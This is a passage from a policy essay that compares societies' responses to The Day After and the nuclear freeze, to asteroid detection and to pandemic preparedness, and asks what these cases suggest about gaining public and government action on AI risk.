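On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and its surroundings. Nuclear freeze campaigners organised viewing parties, conservatives predicted hysteria, and doctors cleared their schedules to help distraught viewers. Overpeck reports that telephone helplines received few calls.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. After the film, people thought more about nuclear war, and more of them intended to do something about it. But they felt less able to make a difference, less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war and less keen to survive one. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the publicity around the film must have contributed.

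For *Before and after The Day After* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues telephoned people across the country on the evening of the film's broadcast, both before and after it aired. The film did not change people's views of nuclear war or weapons, and the researchers found no new wave of activism. The only surprise was that it helped Reagan. Fiske lists more than a dozen studies that found no effect on the policies people favoured, and reports that the extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

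The film didn't change policy views, but it had little room to, because most people already supported a freeze, just as most Americans already support safety rules for AI. It did make nuclear war more salient, though only briefly, and salience is what AI lacks. The film also came after the public's sense that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982, as Powell points out in a master's thesis on the period.

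President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed", and he ordered faster work on missile defence. Overpeck finds no immediate change in Reagan's foreign policy, and Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe.

Trippenbach and colleagues object that the film is a poor precedent for AI, because in 1983 people still remembered the destruction of cities. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons did, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of other cities. The objection is partly fair, since no one has seen an AI catastrophe, but memory doesn't explain why the movement arose when it did. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer describes how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980, when memories of the war were fresher. By 1983, most Americans had been born after 1945. Memory may have made the danger believable,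 but people protested only when war seemed close and campaigners had given them something to demand.

Interest has since faded again. FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) warned that the threat of nuclear disaster was growing while the public no longer treated it as a current issue.

### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, or a chance of roughly 1 in 5,000 in any century. No such impact has happened in recorded history. If people can respond only to dangers they have experienced, governments can be expected to ignore this one.

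Astronomers persuaded the US government to take the threat from asteroids seriously. In the early 1990s Congress asked NASA to study the problem. In July 1994 telescopes showed fragments of a comet hitting Jupiter and leaving dark marks, some as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it had met the goal by 2011. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020, but by then NASA had found only roughly 40%.

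Funding came slowly, and in 2009 NASA spent about $4 million on the search. In February 2013 a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. By 2019 the budget was about $150 million. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The mission cost around $325 million, or about one dollar per American.

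The public approved of monitoring asteroids but did not have to campaign for it. In a 2018 Pew survey, 62% of Americans said it should be a top priority for NASA, but they were ranking NASA's tasks, and hardly anyone would name asteroids as the country's most important problem. When astronomers estimated in February 2025 that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 had about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, they kept observing it until the chance fell to almost nothing. The story was in the news for a few weeks.

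Low probability evidently did not stop governments from spending money on asteroids. The median sceptic in the eight-week exercise put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, about six times the chance that a kilometre-wide asteroid will hit Earth in a century. Such an impact would probably not kill everyone. By the standard that governments apply to asteroids, even the sceptics' estimate would justify spending money on AI safety.

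But asteroids are politically much easier than AI. Astronomers can calculate an orbit decades ahead and agree on the answer, while AI experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. No company has a financial reason to lobby against asteroid defense. Asteroid specialists also worked for or with a government agency whose budget grew if officials believed them, while many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies that a safety law would restrict.

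### Pandemics

Pandemics are the least abstract of the four dangers. Influenza killed about 675,000 Americans in 1918 and 1919, and this century has seen SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and a large outbreak of Ebola in 2014. Specialists repeatedly warned that something worse would come. After each alarm, governments found emergency money and then let preparations decay. American officials handed out tens of millions of protective masks from the national stockpile in 2009 and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived. In 2018 the White House closed the National Security Council's separate office for global health security.

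An expert assessment did not predict how badly the United States would cope with Covid-19. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the country the best prepared of 195, though it warned that no country was fully prepared.

Almost everyone then went through the first four steps from warning to action with COVID-19. People heard about the danger, believed it and felt it, and in spring 2020 Americans named it the country's most important problem more often than anything else. They also acted by staying at home, and companies developed effective vaccines in less than a year.

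Pandemic preparedness did not remain a priority. In March 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, about 180 times as much. In August 2025 the health department began cancelling 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million, and in January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization. Some work continued elsewhere, such as the pandemic agreement that the organisation's members had adopted in May 2025.

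Forgetting is only part of the explanation. Many people remembered the pandemic well and resented the closed schools, the mask rules and the pressure to get vaccinated. By 2023 at least 30 American states had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. After living through a disaster, people may be more determined to prevent a repeat of the response than a repeat of the disaster.

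A serious AI accident may not settle the argument over AI risk. Yudkowsky suggested that people neglect extinction partly because they have no examples to remember. But over a million Americans died of COVID-19, and the US government still cut back its pandemic defences within a few years. An AI accident might similarly produce a burst of new rules, then a campaign against them if they proved expensive or clumsy.

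### Comparing the cases

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Asteroids | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | None until the 1985 hole, but skin cancer was familiar | Two cities in 1945 | About 1,500 injuries in 2013 | More than a million American deaths from COVID-19 |
| Time to impact | Decades | Unknown, then minutes | Usually centuries or more | Unknown, but new outbreaks every few years |
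| Cost of action | Low once substitutes existed | Giving up new weapons in the middle of a rivalry | About $1 per American for the deflection test | Tens of billions of dollars, plus limits on daily life in an outbreak |
| Number of actors | A few large chemical companies | Mainly two governments | Mainly one space agency | Almost every government |
| Organised opposition | Strong until 1986 | Strong, led by the White House | Almost none | Weak before COVID-19, strong after it |
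| Mass or elite route | Shoppers first, then officials and industry | Mass movement, then negotiation between leaders | Elite | Elite, with bursts of public alarm |
| Result | Phase-out, and the ozone layer is recovering | No freeze, but large cuts later | Most large asteroids found, one successful test | Fast vaccines, poor preparation |

Societies do sometimes respond to abstract threats. Americans stopped buying spray cans when ozone loss was still a theory, and societies have also responded to the threat of a large asteroid impact, which is about as remote as a danger can be. If visible harm mattered most, societies would have handled pandemics best of the four threats and asteroids worst, but the order is closer to the reverse.

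A narrower version of the claim, about individuals, holds up. Most people did not feel strongly about asteroids or rank ozone near the top of their worries, and most of those who expected a nuclear war did nothing about it. In the successful cases, there was a way to act that didn't depend on everyone feeling the danger. NASA could search the sky without asking voters to think about it, and a treaty on CFCs kept working after people lost interest. So a psychological limit on individuals need not limit what a country does, as long as somebody has the authority and money to act for it.

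Organised opposition fits the results better than abstractness does. Specialists succeeded by themselves on asteroids, where nobody stood to lose. On ozone, they made little international progress until the largest producer changed sides. The Reagan administration firmly opposed the nuclear freeze, and even a million marchers could not get it adopted, although they may have moved the government towards a different policy. Pielke cites a review by the political scientist Paul Burstein that helps to explain this pattern. Burstein found that Congress acted in line with public support only about half the time, and that public opinion had much more influence when it was against a measure than when it was for one. Mild approval may therefore be enough when nobody objects, as with a telescope to find asteroids, but not when rich companies want to stop a law.

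As with ozone-depleting chemicals, a small number of companies make AI, but they have no profitable substitute to switch to. Governments also compete over AI, somewhat like the rivalry that made a nuclear freeze so hard. Specialists working quietly therefore seem less likely to succeed with AI than they were with asteroids. But mass public pressure can fade quickly, and the freeze movement lost momentum within about two years of its greatest success at the polls. The ozone case suggests combining specialist work with public pressure, which would need to last only long enough to change what companies can profitably sell or to get a rule passed that stays in force without it.

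Low cost doesn't guarantee success either. Preparing for a pandemic costs very little compared with suffering one, but legislators have to approve the money again every few years, and if the preparation works, nobody can point to the pandemic it prevented. Independent testing of AI systems would have the same problem if it relied on an annual budget.

Four cases can't establish a rule. With six features and only four outcomes, several patterns would fit, and a different choice of cases might have favoured a different one. Most of the evidence is also American. The British and French governments resisted controls on CFCs for years, so the response to ozone depletion would look less farsighted in a comparison based on Europe.

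The sample also leaves out threats that people have forgotten or never noticed. A volcanic eruption large enough to disrupt harvests around the world is far more likely this century than the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid, yet there is no programme for volcanoes comparable to NASA's for asteroids, and few people have heard the danger discussed. A full list of abstract threats might include many more neglected ones, which would make neglect look much more normal than it does in these four cases. It would also include dangers that engineers and officials removed so quietly that nobody remembers them.
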